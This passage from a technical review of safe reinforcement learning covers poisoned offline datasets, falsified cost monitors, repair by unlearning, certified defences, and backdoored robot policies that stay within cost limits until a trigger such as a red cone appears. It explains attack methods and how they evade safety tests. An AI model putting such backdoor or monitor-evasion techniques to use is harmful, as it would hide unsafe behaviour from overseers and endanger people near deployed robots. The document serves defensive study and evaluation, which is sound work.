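The delivery robot example uses T = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and C = 50, and assumes that the long route's cost of 0 is already known and that all records so far are honest. After 100 short trips, the allowance for error is 0.77, so the algorithm treats the short route as if it cost 0.23 and permits it on 85% of trips. Without the allowance for corruption, it would permit the short route on 27% of trips. After 1,000 short trips, the figures are 23% with the allowance for corruption and 22% without it.

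Summing these errors over training gives the overall bound. The sampling terms shrink as 1/√N and sum to order √T, while the C/N terms sum to about C ln T, which the bound also multiplies by the number of state–action pairs. With 1,000 pairs and a million episodes, C is multiplied by about 14,000, so even a small amount of corruption can make the guarantee useless in a large problem.

#### Guessing the budget

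The algorithm needs an estimate of C as input. If the estimate is too low, the violation bound is still of order √T + C, where C is the true value, but the algorithm may wrongly rule out the best policy, so it loses its guarantee on regret. If the estimate is too high, both bounds grow with the estimate instead of the true value.

A low guess is therefore the safer mistake. The drawback is the reward the learner may lose as a result.

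When C is unknown, Stradi and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm with guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to about T. With 10,000 episodes, that means 14 copies. A master algorithm chooses one copy for each episode and shifts towards those that do well. It could favour copies with high guesses because they earn more reward by breaking the limit, so it subtracts a penalty for violations. The penalty is based on the largest possible reward divided by the margin by which the safest policy stays under the limit, the same ratio that gave a safe cap of 50 for the delivery robot. The designer must know a lower bound on that margin that is above zero.

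With this method, regret and violation are again of order √T + C.

#### True costs or recorded costs

Stradi and colleagues measure violation using the expected costs in each episode, E[g_t], rather than the fixed list g. This suits their problem, in which the true costs change. If the changes come from a faulty or dishonest monitor instead, g_t contains the recorded costs, so the theorem limits the recorded violation.

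A bound on recorded violation gives a bound on true violation if the total falsification is limited. Let C* be the difference between true and expected recorded costs, summed over all episodes and state–action pairs. The true violation exceeds the recorded violation by at most C*, so adding C* to the recorded bound gives a bound on true violation. If the recorded bound is small compared with T, the new bound is too, as long as C* is also small compared with T.

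But C may be much smaller than C*, because it measures how much the signals change, not how false they are. In the falsified world described earlier, the monitor misses 80% of short-route costs throughout training. The expected recorded cost stays at 0.2 on every trip, so C = 0. The theorem then guarantees a recorded violation of order √T, while the true violation can grow by 0.8 on every trip.

Similarly, suppose a monitor works for 4,000 trips out of 10,000 and records 0 for the short route on the other 6,000. The fixed cost closest to this sequence is 0, so the definition counts the 4,000 correctly recorded trips as the corruption, and C is 4,000 even though the monitor was wrong 6,000 times. An engineer cannot estimate C* by looking for changes in the records and has to use independent checks of the monitor instead.

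The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed throughout training. It covers problems with finitely many states and actions but does not cover neural networks.

### The 2026 result for single decisions

Another weakness of the 2024 bound is that C includes changes in rewards. An adversary who changes only the rewards can make C proportional to T, which removes the guarantees on both regret and violation. But the guarantee on violation should still hold when only the rewards are false.

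In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) remove this weakness for constrained multi-armed bandits, where the learner makes one decision per round and there are no states to move between, as in the delivery robot's choice of route. Their C counts only changes in the costs, while the rewards may change arbitrarily. They also assume that some strategy stays strictly below the limit in every round, as the long route does.

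The results depend on what the learner can observe. With full feedback, it observes the cost of every option after each round. Regret and violation are then both of order √T + C, and the learner does not need C as an input. A real delivery robot has only bandit feedback, so it observes only the cost of the route it took. Violation is then still of order √T + C, but regret rises to √T + C√T.

With T = 10,000 and C = 50, ignoring constants and logarithms, violation is about 150 and regret is about 5,100. Rewards in this setting differ by at most 1 per round, so this regret is about half the maximum possible.

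The designer can reduce regret by exploring for longer. Stradi and colleagues' algorithm for bandit feedback begins with about T^β rounds in which it tries every option equally often, and the designer chooses β. The figures above use β = 1/2, or about 100 rounds of exploration. With β = 3/4, exploration takes about 1,000 rounds, regret falls to about 1,500, and violation rises to about 1,050. During exploration, the robot takes the short route on half of its trips, two and a half times the limit, even if no record is false.

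## Poisoned datasets: measured damage, repair and certified limits

The theorems on corruption budgets cover single decisions and problems with finitely many states. Offline safe reinforcement learning usually trains neural networks on large logs, and most of the evidence about poisoning those networks comes from experiments.

### What 5% of false records can do

In *Safe-RULE*, Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026) poisoned logged data for four simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In PointGoal a simple robot must reach goals and avoid hazards, and in PointPush it must push a box to a goal. In CarCircle a car drives in circles and must stay inside a boundary. In AntVelocity a four-legged robot earns reward for running but must obey a speed limit.

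They added unsafe trajectories to the logs and set the recorded cost of every added step to 0. The trajectories came from policies with one of three aims:

- Max Cost: incur as much cost as possible.
- Max Reward: earn as much reward as possible, with no regard for cost.
- Min Reward: earn as little reward as possible.

Max Cost and Max Reward trajectories also received high recorded rewards, so a learner would see them as both safe and profitable. (For Min Reward, the paper's main text describes high recorded rewards and its appendix low ones.)

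The added trajectories made up 5% or 15% of each dataset. Jiang and colleagues trained BCQ-Lagrangian, CPQ, COptiDICE and BEAR-Lagrangian on these datasets with a cost limit of 10. BEAR-Lagrangian, like BCQ-Lagrangian, keeps the policy close to the logged data.

Of the 96 resulting policies, 77 exceeded the cost limit. With 5% Max Cost poison, BCQ-Lagrangian had a cost of 88.8 on CarCircle, almost nine times the limit. With 15%, BEAR-Lagrangian had a cost of 520 on AntVelocity.

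Poisoning may not have caused all 77 violations, because CPQ and COptiDICE also went over budget on most tasks in Haroon and Fleming's tests on unpoisoned logs.

A low cost sometimes meant that a poisoned policy was useless rather than careful. CPQ stayed within the cost limit in 14 of its 24 cases, but six of those were AntVelocity policies with a cost of 0 and a reward of about −3,000. After repair, the same policies earned rewards between 930 and 1,970.

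### Why more poison sometimes does less damage

Raising the poisoned share from 5% to 15% increased the cost in 21 of the 48 comparisons, reduced it in 21 and left it unchanged in six. The largest drop, from 123.9 to 5.1, was for BCQ-Lagrangian on AntVelocity with Min Reward poison.

Jiang and colleagues do not explain why the cost sometimes fell, but their reward figures suggest that some robots became worse at moving and so reached fewer hazards. The reward fell in 18 of the 21 cases where the cost fell, compared with 11 of the 21 where the cost rose. With more Max Cost poison, for example, COptiDICE's cost on AntVelocity fell from 108 to 40 and its reward from 2,942 to 1,261. Min Reward poison, which directly trains the robot to fail at its task, accounts for 10 of the 21 drops in cost.

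The attack adds the most extreme trajectories first, so a larger share includes milder ones, which may also contribute. Chance probably plays a part too, since the paper gives no error bars or number of repeated runs.

A heavily poisoned policy can pass a cost test by doing nothing, so an engineer who suspects poisoning should look at cost and reward together.

### Where a small budget does most harm

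The poisoned share is also a crude measure because some records matter far more than others. Two studies from 2025 examined which records an attacker with a small poisoning budget should target. Both used learners that maximise reward with no cost limit.

Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe an attack that finds short, rare sequences of decisions in the log and alters them slightly to resemble common ones. Changing 1% of the data by about 5% cut average reward across four learners and four tasks by 83%, or by 90% when the attacker could also use features from a trained network.

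In this attack, poisoning more of the data did more damage. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common offline method, earned a reward of 3,132 on a simulated two-legged walker with clean data, 438 with 1% of the data altered and 322 with 5% altered. An attacker who could see only 1% of the dataset still cut the reward by 70%.

Rare sequences matter in a driving log, which may hold thousands of straight stretches but only a few sharp turns. If the turns disappear, the policy cannot learn to turn from the rest of the log. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, if the new policy chooses each action up to C times as often as it appears in the log, the policy may produce a sequence of l actions up to C^l times as often, and their bound on the learner's error grows by the same factor. For C = 2 and l = 5, the factor is 32. One fabricated trip overturned the delivery robot's safety test through the same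 kind of multiplication. The bound is a worst case and does not predict the actual error.

*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) ranks records by temporal-difference error δ_i, the gap between the critic's estimate for an action and the target implied by the recorded reward and next state. A record with a larger gap moves the critic more. If changing record i by ε_i does damage proportional to |δ_i|ε_i, and the attacker has a fixed budget for the sum of the ε_i², the damage is greatest when each ε_i is proportional to |δ_i|.

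On the walker task, this attack cut CQL's return from 3,718 to 681. Equal-sized changes to the records with the largest gaps cut it to 929, and random noise only to 3,152. Spreading what appears to be the same total change over ten times as many records reduced the loss in return from 82% to 28%. That comparison overstates the advantage of concentrating the changes, because the theory measures the budget as a sum of squares, and by that measure the spread-out version uses only a tenth as much. Qiu and colleagues also say the attack evades detection, but they report no test of this.

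Neither study measured cost, but the same reasoning probably applies to it. A log from careful operators contains few records of danger, so altering those few could remove most of a learner's information about a hazard.

### Repairing a policy by unlearning

Once someone has found the poisoned records, the surest remedy is to delete them and retrain from scratch. Unlearning tries to get a similar policy with less computation by adjusting the poisoned one.

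*TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learners without a cost limit. The method first trains the policy to choose actions with low estimated value in states from the unwanted trajectories, and actions with high estimated value elsewhere. It then pulls the value estimates for the remaining data back towards the original ones. In tests with three simulated robots and six learners, it took about 1.5% as long as retraining, and average returns were within about 2% of those of retrained policies.

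Gong and colleagues check whether a trajectory still influences the policy by comparing the policy's value estimates with those of copies known to have trained on that trajectory. By this test, the method removed the influence of 94.8% of the unwanted trajectories. After ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data, the test still flagged 44% to 74% of them, depending on the task.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Its first phase changes the value estimates in exactly the states that the test examines, so a policy could pass because those estimates changed, even if the trajectory still affects its behaviour elsewhere. The test also detects only about 80% of the trajectories that a policy did train on.

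#### Adding cost to the repair

Safe-RULE, the method of Jiang and colleagues, extends unlearning to policies with a cost limit. It starts from the poisoned policy and its two critics, then trains them for 5,000 more steps on both kinds of data:

| Part | On clean records | On poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| Reward critic | Ordinary training | Lower the estimate below a typical clean value |
| Cost critic | Ordinary training | Raise the estimate above 10.5 |
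| Policy | High estimated reward, with estimated cost within 10 | Low estimated reward and high estimated cost |

The target of 10.5 is the cost limit κ = 10 plus a margin σ = 0.5. On the poisoned set D_f, the cost critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\operatorname{softplus}(\kappa+\sigma-Q_c(s,a))\big],\qquad \operatorname{softplus}(x)=\ln(1+e^x).$$

The softplus function is large when the estimate is below the target and approaches zero as the estimate rises above it, so it pushes the estimate up less and less. The reward critic uses the same function in the opposite direction.

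Jiang and colleagues prove that the share of poisoned records the cost critic still rates as within the limit is at most the average loss divided by σ. This guarantees little at the published settings, where σ is 0.5. If every estimate equals the target of 10.5, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the bound is 139%. The bound becomes useful only when the estimates are well above the target, and even then it applies to the critic rather than the robot's behaviour.

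The policy's aim on poisoned records is harder to defend. Jiang and colleagues say that steering the policy towards actions with high estimated cost moves it away from the poisoned regions. But after the critics change, the poisoned actions have high estimated cost and low estimated reward, so a policy could satisfy the aim by continuing to take them. The clean records encourage better behaviour but may contain little information about states that only the poisoned trajectories visit.

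An adaptive weight limits how much reward the repair loses. The weight rises while the policy's actions in poisoned states have estimated costs below 10.5, and falls once those costs are above 10.5. For BCQ-Lagrangian on AntVelocity, repair with the adaptive weight lost 23 points of reward, compared with 739 for a fixed weight of 1, and removed almost as much cost.

TrajDeleter raises the same concern, since it defines forgetting as doing worse in the states of the forgotten trajectories. Retraining on clean data would not train the policy to do badly there. Anyone who repairs a policy this way should test it from those states, because a robot may still reach them.

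### How well the repair worked

Repair reduced the number of policies over the limit from 77 to 31. The table counts cases out of 24 for each learner.

| Learner | Over limit when poisoned | Over limit after repair | Reward fell during repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 23 | 16 | 13 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| CPQ | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| COptiDICE | 24 | 12 | 16 |

No policy that was within the limit before repair exceeded it afterwards. A fall in reward is not always a failure, because a poisoned policy may have earned the extra reward by breaking the limit. Individual results with Max Cost poison varied widely:

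| Learner, task and poisoned share | Cost before → after (limit 10) | Reward before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian, CarCircle, 5% | 88.8 → 10.2 | 285 → 314 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian, AntVelocity, 15% | 520.3 → 2.3 | 2,738 → 2,535 |
| CPQ, CarCircle, 15% | 195.9 → 0.7 | 174 → 345 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian, AntVelocity, 15% | 74.2 → 10.1 | 2,898 → 1,801 |
| COptiDICE, CarCircle, 5% | 94.1 → 38.3 | 191 → 175 |
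| CPQ, PointGoal, 15% | 42.1 → 21.9 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

Repair failed most clearly for CPQ on PointGoal, where the repaired policy still incurred twice the permitted cost and received almost no reward. BCQ-Lagrangian on AntVelocity came close to the cost limit but lost 38% of its reward.

BCQ-Lagrangian improves greatly on CarCircle, but its cost of 10.2 is still over the limit. Ten of the 31 remaining violations exceeded the limit by less than 1. The paper's table of variants gives a cost of 7.6 for what appears to be the same repair, which would be within the limit. Differences of this size mean little without repeated runs.

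In that table, the cost was lower with corrected critics than without in seven of sixteen cases and higher in eight. The reward was higher in ten, so the correction seems to help performance more than safety.

### Fine-tuning and retraining

Fine-tuning continues training on the clean records alone. It is simple, but it does not directly train the policy to stop taking a poisoned action in a state that the clean records rarely cover. Jiang and colleagues report that, under Max Cost poison, their repair did better than fine-tuning and the original TrajDeleter, and slightly worse than training from scratch on clean data.

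Safe-RULE compares less favourably with a version of TrajDeleter that Jiang and colleagues modified to take cost into account as well. They tested both on BCQ-Lagrangian with 5% Max Cost poison. The modified TrajDeleter's cost was 7.4 on PointGoal, against 17.5 for Safe-RULE, 1.7 against 10.2 on CarCircle, 7.7 against 21.4 on AntVelocity, and 12.6 against 14.4 on PointPush. Safe-RULE's costs were all over the limit, though it earned more reward on three of the four tasks. With BEAR-Lagrangian, the modified TrajDeleter sometimes destroyed the policy. On CarCircle its reward fell to 6, while Safe-RULE's was 353.

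Safe-RULE's main advantage over retraining is speed. With CPQ, it took 5.5 to 9.2 minutes, while retraining took 132 to 276. But even the longest retraining run took less than five hours on one graphics processor, which is a short time to spend on a robot that will work near people. Retraining also removes every influence of the deleted records, which unlearning cannot guarantee. At this scale, unlearning makes most sense as a stopgap while retraining runs. It would be more valuable for a policy that takes weeks to train.

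### When nobody knows which records are false

Both unlearning and retraining need a list of the poisoned records. Jiang and colleagues assume that an earlier detection step supplies a correct list, and they acknowledge that their method cannot remove undetected poison.

An incomplete list of poisoned records may leave enough of them in the dataset to put the policy over the limit. If 15% of a dataset is poisoned and a detector finds two thirds of the poisoned records, about 5.6% of the remaining records are poisoned. A share of 5% put the policy over the limit in 40 of the 48 cases. Safe-RULE would treat the missed records as clean and keep training on their false costs. If the list included genuine records, the cost critic would learn that safe actions are dangerous.

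Detection of altered records can be very poor. Zhou and colleagues ran GradCon, a widely used anomaly detector, on data in which they had altered 5% of the records. It found about a quarter of the altered records, and only 8% of its alarms were correct. In a log of 10,000 records with 500 altered, it would raise about 1,600 alarms and find about 125 altered records, compared with 80 if 1,600 records were chosen at random.

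The relabelled trajectories in the Safe-RULE experiments should be easier to find. Only their labels are false, so an engineer who knows where the hazards were can recompute the costs from the recorded positions and look for mismatches. This check fails if the positions are also false, or if nobody can write down the cost as a function of the state.

An attacker may also target the list of trajectories to unlearn. *UBA-ORL* (2026) studies the security risks of this unlearning, particularly backdoors that it activates. Requests to forget data therefore need the same checks as new data.

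#### Weighting data by a trusted set

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, avoid the need for a list by using a set of trajectories that someone has verified. They train a classifier to distinguish the verified trajectories from the main dataset. If d(τ) is the classifier's estimated probability that trajectory τ is from the verified set, the trajectory's weight is

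$$w(\tau)=\frac{d(\tau)}{1-d(\tau)},$$

with a floor of 0.001 and a cap of 2. The policy then learns to imitate the main dataset, copying trajectories with high weights more closely.

With equal numbers of examples from each source and a perfect classifier, w is a trajectory's frequency in clean data divided by its frequency in the mixture. If 40% of the data is corrupt, a trajectory that can only be clean gets a weight of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7, and one that can only be corrupt gets the minimum weight.

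Pandian and Baheri corrupted the actions, states, transitions or rewards of between 20% and 100% of trajectories in four simulated robot tasks. Their method kept more than 80% of its performance on clean data with up to 60% of trajectories corrupted. Two offline reinforcement learning methods, BCQ and BRAC, did much worse, and their performance did not fall steadily as corruption increased. The Safe-RULE results were similarly uneven.

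The error bound is independent of the amount of corruption only if the cap is at least 1/(1 − the corrupted share). With a cap of 2, this holds for corruption up to 50%. The theory therefore does not cover the good results at 100% corruption, which are puzzling because no clean trajectories are left to favour. The "small" verified set was 20% of the expert trajectories. Someone with that much verified data could train on it alone, but the experiments do not test this alternative.

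Imitation never uses the recorded cost, so falsely recording a trajectory's cost as 0 cannot make the policy more likely to copy it. If every verified trajectory stays within the cost limit, other trajectories that do so should also get higher weights. But Pandian and Baheri measured only reward, so this is a reasonable guess.

### Certified limits from voting

A certified defence limits the effect of a given number of altered records, whatever they contain, so nobody has to find them first.

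*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) was the first published framework of this kind for offline reinforcement learning. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups, based only on that trajectory's contents. A separate policy trains on each group, and the 50 policies vote on every action. Adding or removing one trajectory affects one group and so at most one vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old one leaves its group and the new one may join another.

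Suppose 38 policies vote to brake and 12 to continue. Each corrupted policy can move one vote from braking to continuing, which narrows the lead of 26 by two. The robot therefore still brakes after any 12 changes to the log, or any six replacements. Likewise, if the log already contains up to 12 changes, they cannot have altered this decision.

The certificate shows that an action is stable, not that it is safe. If the clean data would have taught the robot to drive on even when that is unsafe, the vote makes that decision just as hard to change. Each policy also learns from only a fiftieth of the data. Wu and colleagues tried adding up votes over several recent steps. This helped in the Atari game Freeway, where the right action changes slowly, but voting on single steps was often better in Breakout and a driving task.

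Wu and colleagues can also certify a minimum total reward by searching every course of events that a corrupted vote could cause. This requires an environment with no randomness, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search had to stop after 400 steps in Freeway, where games normally last 2,000, and after 75 in Breakout, where they normally last 600.

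### Certified limits from noise

Liu and colleagues use differential privacy, a technique for hiding whether any one person's data contributed to a result. During training, they limit how much each trajectory can change the network in one update, then add random noise. Training on the same data can therefore produce many different policies, and changing a few trajectories only slightly shifts the probability of each.

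Let D and D̃ be datasets that differ in at most r trajectories. For any set S of policies, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[\text{training on }D\text{ gives a policy in }S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{training on }\tilde D\text{ gives a policy in }S]+\delta .$$

Here ε and δ are privacy parameters. For the same δ, more noise makes ε smaller, and a larger r makes it bigger. If the total reward is always between 0 and b, it follows that

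$$J_r(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\;e^{-\varepsilon}\big(J_r(\pi)-b\,\delta\big),$$

where π and π̃ are the policies from D and D̃. When δ is negligible, an ε of 0.69 guarantees half the original reward, because e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.5. Unlike COPA's reward certificate, this one allows random environments and continuous actions.

Liu and colleagues certified a drop of at most 50% with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned in Freeway and 2.05% in Breakout. They contrast the Freeway figure with 0.008% for COPA, but the two figures cannot describe the same dataset, because 0.008% of their 976 Freeway trajectories is less than a tenth of one trajectory.

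The noise lowers reward even when the data is not poisoned. A standard deep Q-network's average reward in Freeway fell from 20.1 without noise to between 16.0 and 16.9 with it. In Breakout, the strongest noise cut that network's average reward from 385 to 268 and another learner's from 389 to 103.

The strength of a certificate also depends on whether it counts trajectories or individual records. In Freeway, the certified 7.17% is about 70 whole trajectories. Liu and colleagues also certify against changes to individual records, and can tolerate about 700 out of two million. An attack like the one by Zhou and colleagues, which alters 1% of records, would change 20,000 in a dataset of that size and could touch every trajectory. A certificate for 7% of trajectories therefore gives no protection against an attack on 1% of records spread across the log, or against a camera that has the same blind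 spot in every trajectory.

Wu and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method, advising users not to trust its guarantee if an attacker can change many trajectories or the training algorithm.

### A certificate for cost

Both certificates cover individual actions and total reward but not cost, so a poisoned policy could meet the reward guarantee while exceeding its cost limit.

The mathematics of Liu and colleagues would allow a cost bound, although they do not derive one. Their inequality for expected values works in both directions and applies to any bounded quantity that depends on the trained policy. If the total true cost is always between 0 and b, it gives

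$$J_c(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}J_c(\pi)+b\,\delta .$$

For example, suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, each with a cost of at most 1, so b = 1,000. With ε = 0.69 and δ = 0.001, poisoning could at most double the average cost per episode and add 1. To guarantee a limit of 10, the policy trained on clean data would need an average cost per episode of 4.5 or less.

Such a bound would cover the average over the policies that noisy training might produce, so the one policy a factory installs could still be worse. Someone would also have to measure J_c(π) with true costs on a policy trained on trusted data, by running it in the real environment or a matching simulator.

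## Hidden triggers: policies that pass safety tests and fail later

Most of the poisoned policies in the Safe-RULE experiments broke their cost limit in ordinary use, so anyone who measured their true cost would have noticed. A backdoored policy can pass that test because it stays within the limit until a chosen trigger appears, such as an odd sensor reading or a particular arrangement of objects.

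### A backdoor in a constrained policy

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, define a backdoor for policies with a cost limit κ. A backdoored policy π satisfies

$$J_c(\pi\mid\text{no trigger})\;\le\;\kappa\;<\;J_c(\pi\mid\text{trigger}),\qquad J_r(\pi\mid\text{trigger})\;\ge\;J_r(\pi\mid\text{no trigger}).$$

Under the second condition, the reward does not fall when the trigger appears, so an operator who watches only how well the robot does its job sees nothing wrong.

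The delivery robot has two routes and a cost limit of 0.2 per trip. Suppose a backdoored version takes the short route on 19% of ordinary trips and on every trip that starts with a red cone at the depot. If a cone is there on 1% of trips, the average cost is 0.99 × 0.19 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.198, so the robot meets its limit even with the triggered trips included. But an attacker who knows about the cone can put one out every morning, which raises the average cost to 1 and the average reward from about 6.8 to 10. Testers can't learn how the robot behaves with the cone from trips without it, however many they run.

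### Backdoors that lower reward

Early work on backdoors in reinforcement learning had no cost limit, and the attacker only wanted the policy to lose. In TrojDRL (Kiourti and colleagues, 2019), the trigger is a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the corner of a game screen. The attacker adds the patch to a small share of the training images and alters the rewards that follow, so the policy learns to act badly whenever the patch appears. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on four Atari games. The patch cut the average score from 445 to 33 in Breakout and from 1,663 to 141 in Seaquest.

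Later attacks used different triggers or different ways of planting the backdoor. In BACKDOORL (2021), the trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent, so the attacker never tampers with the victim's inputs. BadRL (2024) poisons very few samples, and BAFFLE (2024) plants the backdoor in a dataset for offline learning.

An attacker may not need to interfere with training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes a backdoor added to a finished network by editing its weights, so that one input feature activates a path through the network to the attacker's chosen action. The smaller the edits at the input end of that path, the harder it is to detect a change in performance on clean inputs. Accurate training records are therefore not enough, and a buyer also needs to know that the delivered weights are the ones training produced.

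### Attacks on the inputs of an honest policy

An attacker who cannot tamper with training can still make a policy unsafe by falsifying what it observes after deployment. The attacker must keep altering the inputs while the robot runs, usually with a new change computed for each state, whereas a backdoor responds to a simple trigger fixed in advance.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, found that an attacker can cause violations just by trying to raise the policy's reward. The best constrained policy earns the most reward possible within the cost limit, so any behaviour that earns more must exceed the limit. False observations that raise an optimal policy's reward must therefore also push its cost over the limit. The best policy for the delivery robot, for example, earns 6.8, and the robot can earn more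 only by taking the short route on more than 20% of trips, which would exceed the limit. The argument does not cover a suboptimal policy, whose reward could rise without a violation.

The tests used simulated robots trained with a PID Lagrangian method. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for speed but must stay in a corridor and under a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for circling but must stay in a region narrower than the circle. The attack could change each observed number by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

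| Task | Reward, before → under attack | Cost, before → under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 625 | 0.2 → 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 359 | 0 → 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 → 714 | 1.3 → 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 296 | 1.3 → 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 122 | 4.6 → 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 232 | 4.5 → 81 |

Cost rose in all six tasks. The attack was meant to raise the reward, but the reward fell in two of them. The attack picks the false observation that leads the policy to the action with the highest estimated future reward, and that estimate assumes the policy receives true observations from then on. This assumption is false if the attack continues, which may explain the drop.

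An older attack, which makes the policy's actions differ as much as possible from its normal ones, was effective at lowering reward but often failed to raise cost. Poor movement may have kept the robots away from hazards, as with some of the heavily poisoned ones. Attacks designed for ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore make a constrained policy look more robust than it is.

Liu and colleagues also bound the cost under attack, but their bound, like the one for CPO, is too loose to certify anything at ordinary settings. If observations can change by 0.05, the policy's action probabilities change by no more than the observation does, and γ = 0.99, the bound permits a discounted cost more than 20,000 above the limit, even though no policy's discounted cost could exceed 100.

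#### Attacking with nothing but recordings

The attacks of Liu and colleagues use the victim's own networks, which an outsider would rarely have. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) showed that 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour can be enough to mount an attack without those networks. The attacker uses these recordings and practice in a similar environment to build three models: one that scores how unlike the safe recordings a state is, one that predicts the next state, and a stand-in for the victim. The attacker then searches for slightly falsified observations that would lead the stand-in towards states unlike the recordings, and feeds them to the real policy.

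In a driving simulator, the attack raised the average number of speeding steps per episode from 0.01 to 11.9, while reward fell only from 257 to 247. It typically caused about as much unsafe behavior when Fan and colleagues used recordings of a different safe policy for the same task instead of recordings from the victim.

They also tried the attack on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track, altering the robot's encoded camera image inside the software. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but in none of the 20 runs without an attack and none of the five runs with random changes of the same size. A real attacker would need access to that software or another way to produce the same change.

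Defences against one of these attacks worked much less well against the other. Liu and colleagues trained some policies under their own attacks, which reduced the cost on Car-Circle to between 1 and 9 but also reduced the reward by about 40%. When Fan and colleagues attacked policies of this kind, the cost was 65 to 67, compared with 97 for an undefended policy. They allowed observation changes of 0.10, twice the size used in that training, which may account for part of the difference. Another defence penalises the policy for changing its actions when its observations change slightly. The version that did best against Fan and colleagues' attack had a cost of 0.8 on Car-Circle, but the same type of policy had a cost of about 90 under Liu and colleagues' attacks.

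An early crash can also hide how dangerous an attack is. On Drone-Circle, larger changes raised the cost per step from 0.09 to 0.26, but they also raised the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%, so the total cost per episode fell at the largest changes.

### When safety is part of the reward

Jiang, Liu and Kong (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, published what Guo and colleagues describe as the first backdoor attack on safe reinforcement learning. It targets policies whose safety rules are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. A typical rule is

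$$\phi=\mathbf F(\text{distance to goal}<r_g)\;\wedge\;\mathbf G(\text{distance to nearest hazard}>r_c),$$

which means that the robot must eventually reach the goal and must always keep its distance from hazards. A robustness score ρ measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or breaks the rule. For the hazard part, it is the smallest distance to a hazard during the episode minus r_c, so it is negative if the robot ever comes too close. The simplest score for the whole rule is the lower of the two parts' scores, and Jiang and colleagues use a smoother version of this.

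Training uses ordinary PPO with ρ as the reward. It has no separate cost or Lagrange multiplier, so it lacks the protection against false rewards that an enforced cost limit gives.

#### What the attacker changes

The attacks differ in their trigger and in which signals the adversary can alter during training. With a passive backdoor, the policy turns unsafe in ordinary states, here whenever the robot comes within 0.3 units of a hazard. An active backdoor uses a state that would not normally occur, here an accelerometer reading of 5, which the adversary must inject after deployment. In the strong version of each attack, the adversary can also replace the robot's actions during training, but must know which actions lead to a violation.

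All four attacks alter rewards. The policy loses reward for entering the trigger states, earns reward inside them for breaking the rule, and gets a bonus for an actual violation. The penalty for entering helps conceal the attack, since without it the policy might learn to seek out hazards from a distance.

Jiang and colleagues poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training steps in four Safety Gym tasks, then counted how many of 1,000 episodes had a violation.

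| Attack | Signals changed | Goal, 0.5% → 2% | Circle | Push | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong passive | actions, rewards | 28.9% → 51.4% | 16.6% → 36.8% | 85.6% → 99.4% | 48.2% → 90.4% |
| Weak passive | rewards | 24.8% → 41.2% | 12.8% → 28.8% | 48.4% → 83.2% | 33.8% → 89.2% |
| Strong active | states, actions, rewards | 12.1% → 60.0% | 15.9% → 49.6% | 64.3% → 97.8% | 47.0% → 90.2% |
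| Weak active | states, rewards | 8.4% → 50.6% | 14.4% → 40.8% | 38.2% → 48.4% | 33.6% → 77.2% |

The results for Push are alarming, but the attacks' success depends heavily on the task. On Circle, no attack caused violations in more than half of the episodes, even at 2%.

#### How well hidden these backdoors are

At 2% poisoning, the policies with an active backdoor also broke the rule without the trigger, in about 11% to 13% of episodes on Goal and Circle and in 20% to 30% on Push and Button. The paper gives no rate for an untampered policy, so it is unclear how many of these violations the attack caused. At 0.5% poisoning, the trigger had almost no effect on Goal. The strong attack led to violations in 12.1% of episodes with the trigger and 10.1% without it, and the weak attack in 8.4% with it and 9.0% without it.

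Passive backdoors may not stay hidden in safety tests, because nobody has to do anything to set them off. On Push, violations under the strong attack at 0.5% came after 234 steps on average, which suggests that the episodes began normally, well away from any hazard. If so, a routine test would have caught this policy, since it failed in 86% of episodes. Jiang and colleagues judge concealment by how well the policy pursues its goal while far from hazards, where it behaves much like an untampered one, but a safety test that counts violations also covers how it behaves near them.

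#### Checking the reward bound

Jiang and colleagues derive how large the false bonus and penalty, r_p, must be. Let Θ be the lowest honest robustness score in any trigger state, a negative number. Their condition is

$$r_p\;>\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,|\Theta| .$$

With their γ of 0.99, the condition becomes r_p > 99|Θ|. They used r_p = 50 and called it large enough, but that is true only if |Θ| is below about 0.505, and they never report Θ.

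The proof also makes a small error by including an extra γ in the numerator when it sums Θ + γΘ + γ²Θ + …, which equals Θ/(1 − γ). The corrected condition is r_p > 100|Θ|, so |Θ| must be below 0.5.

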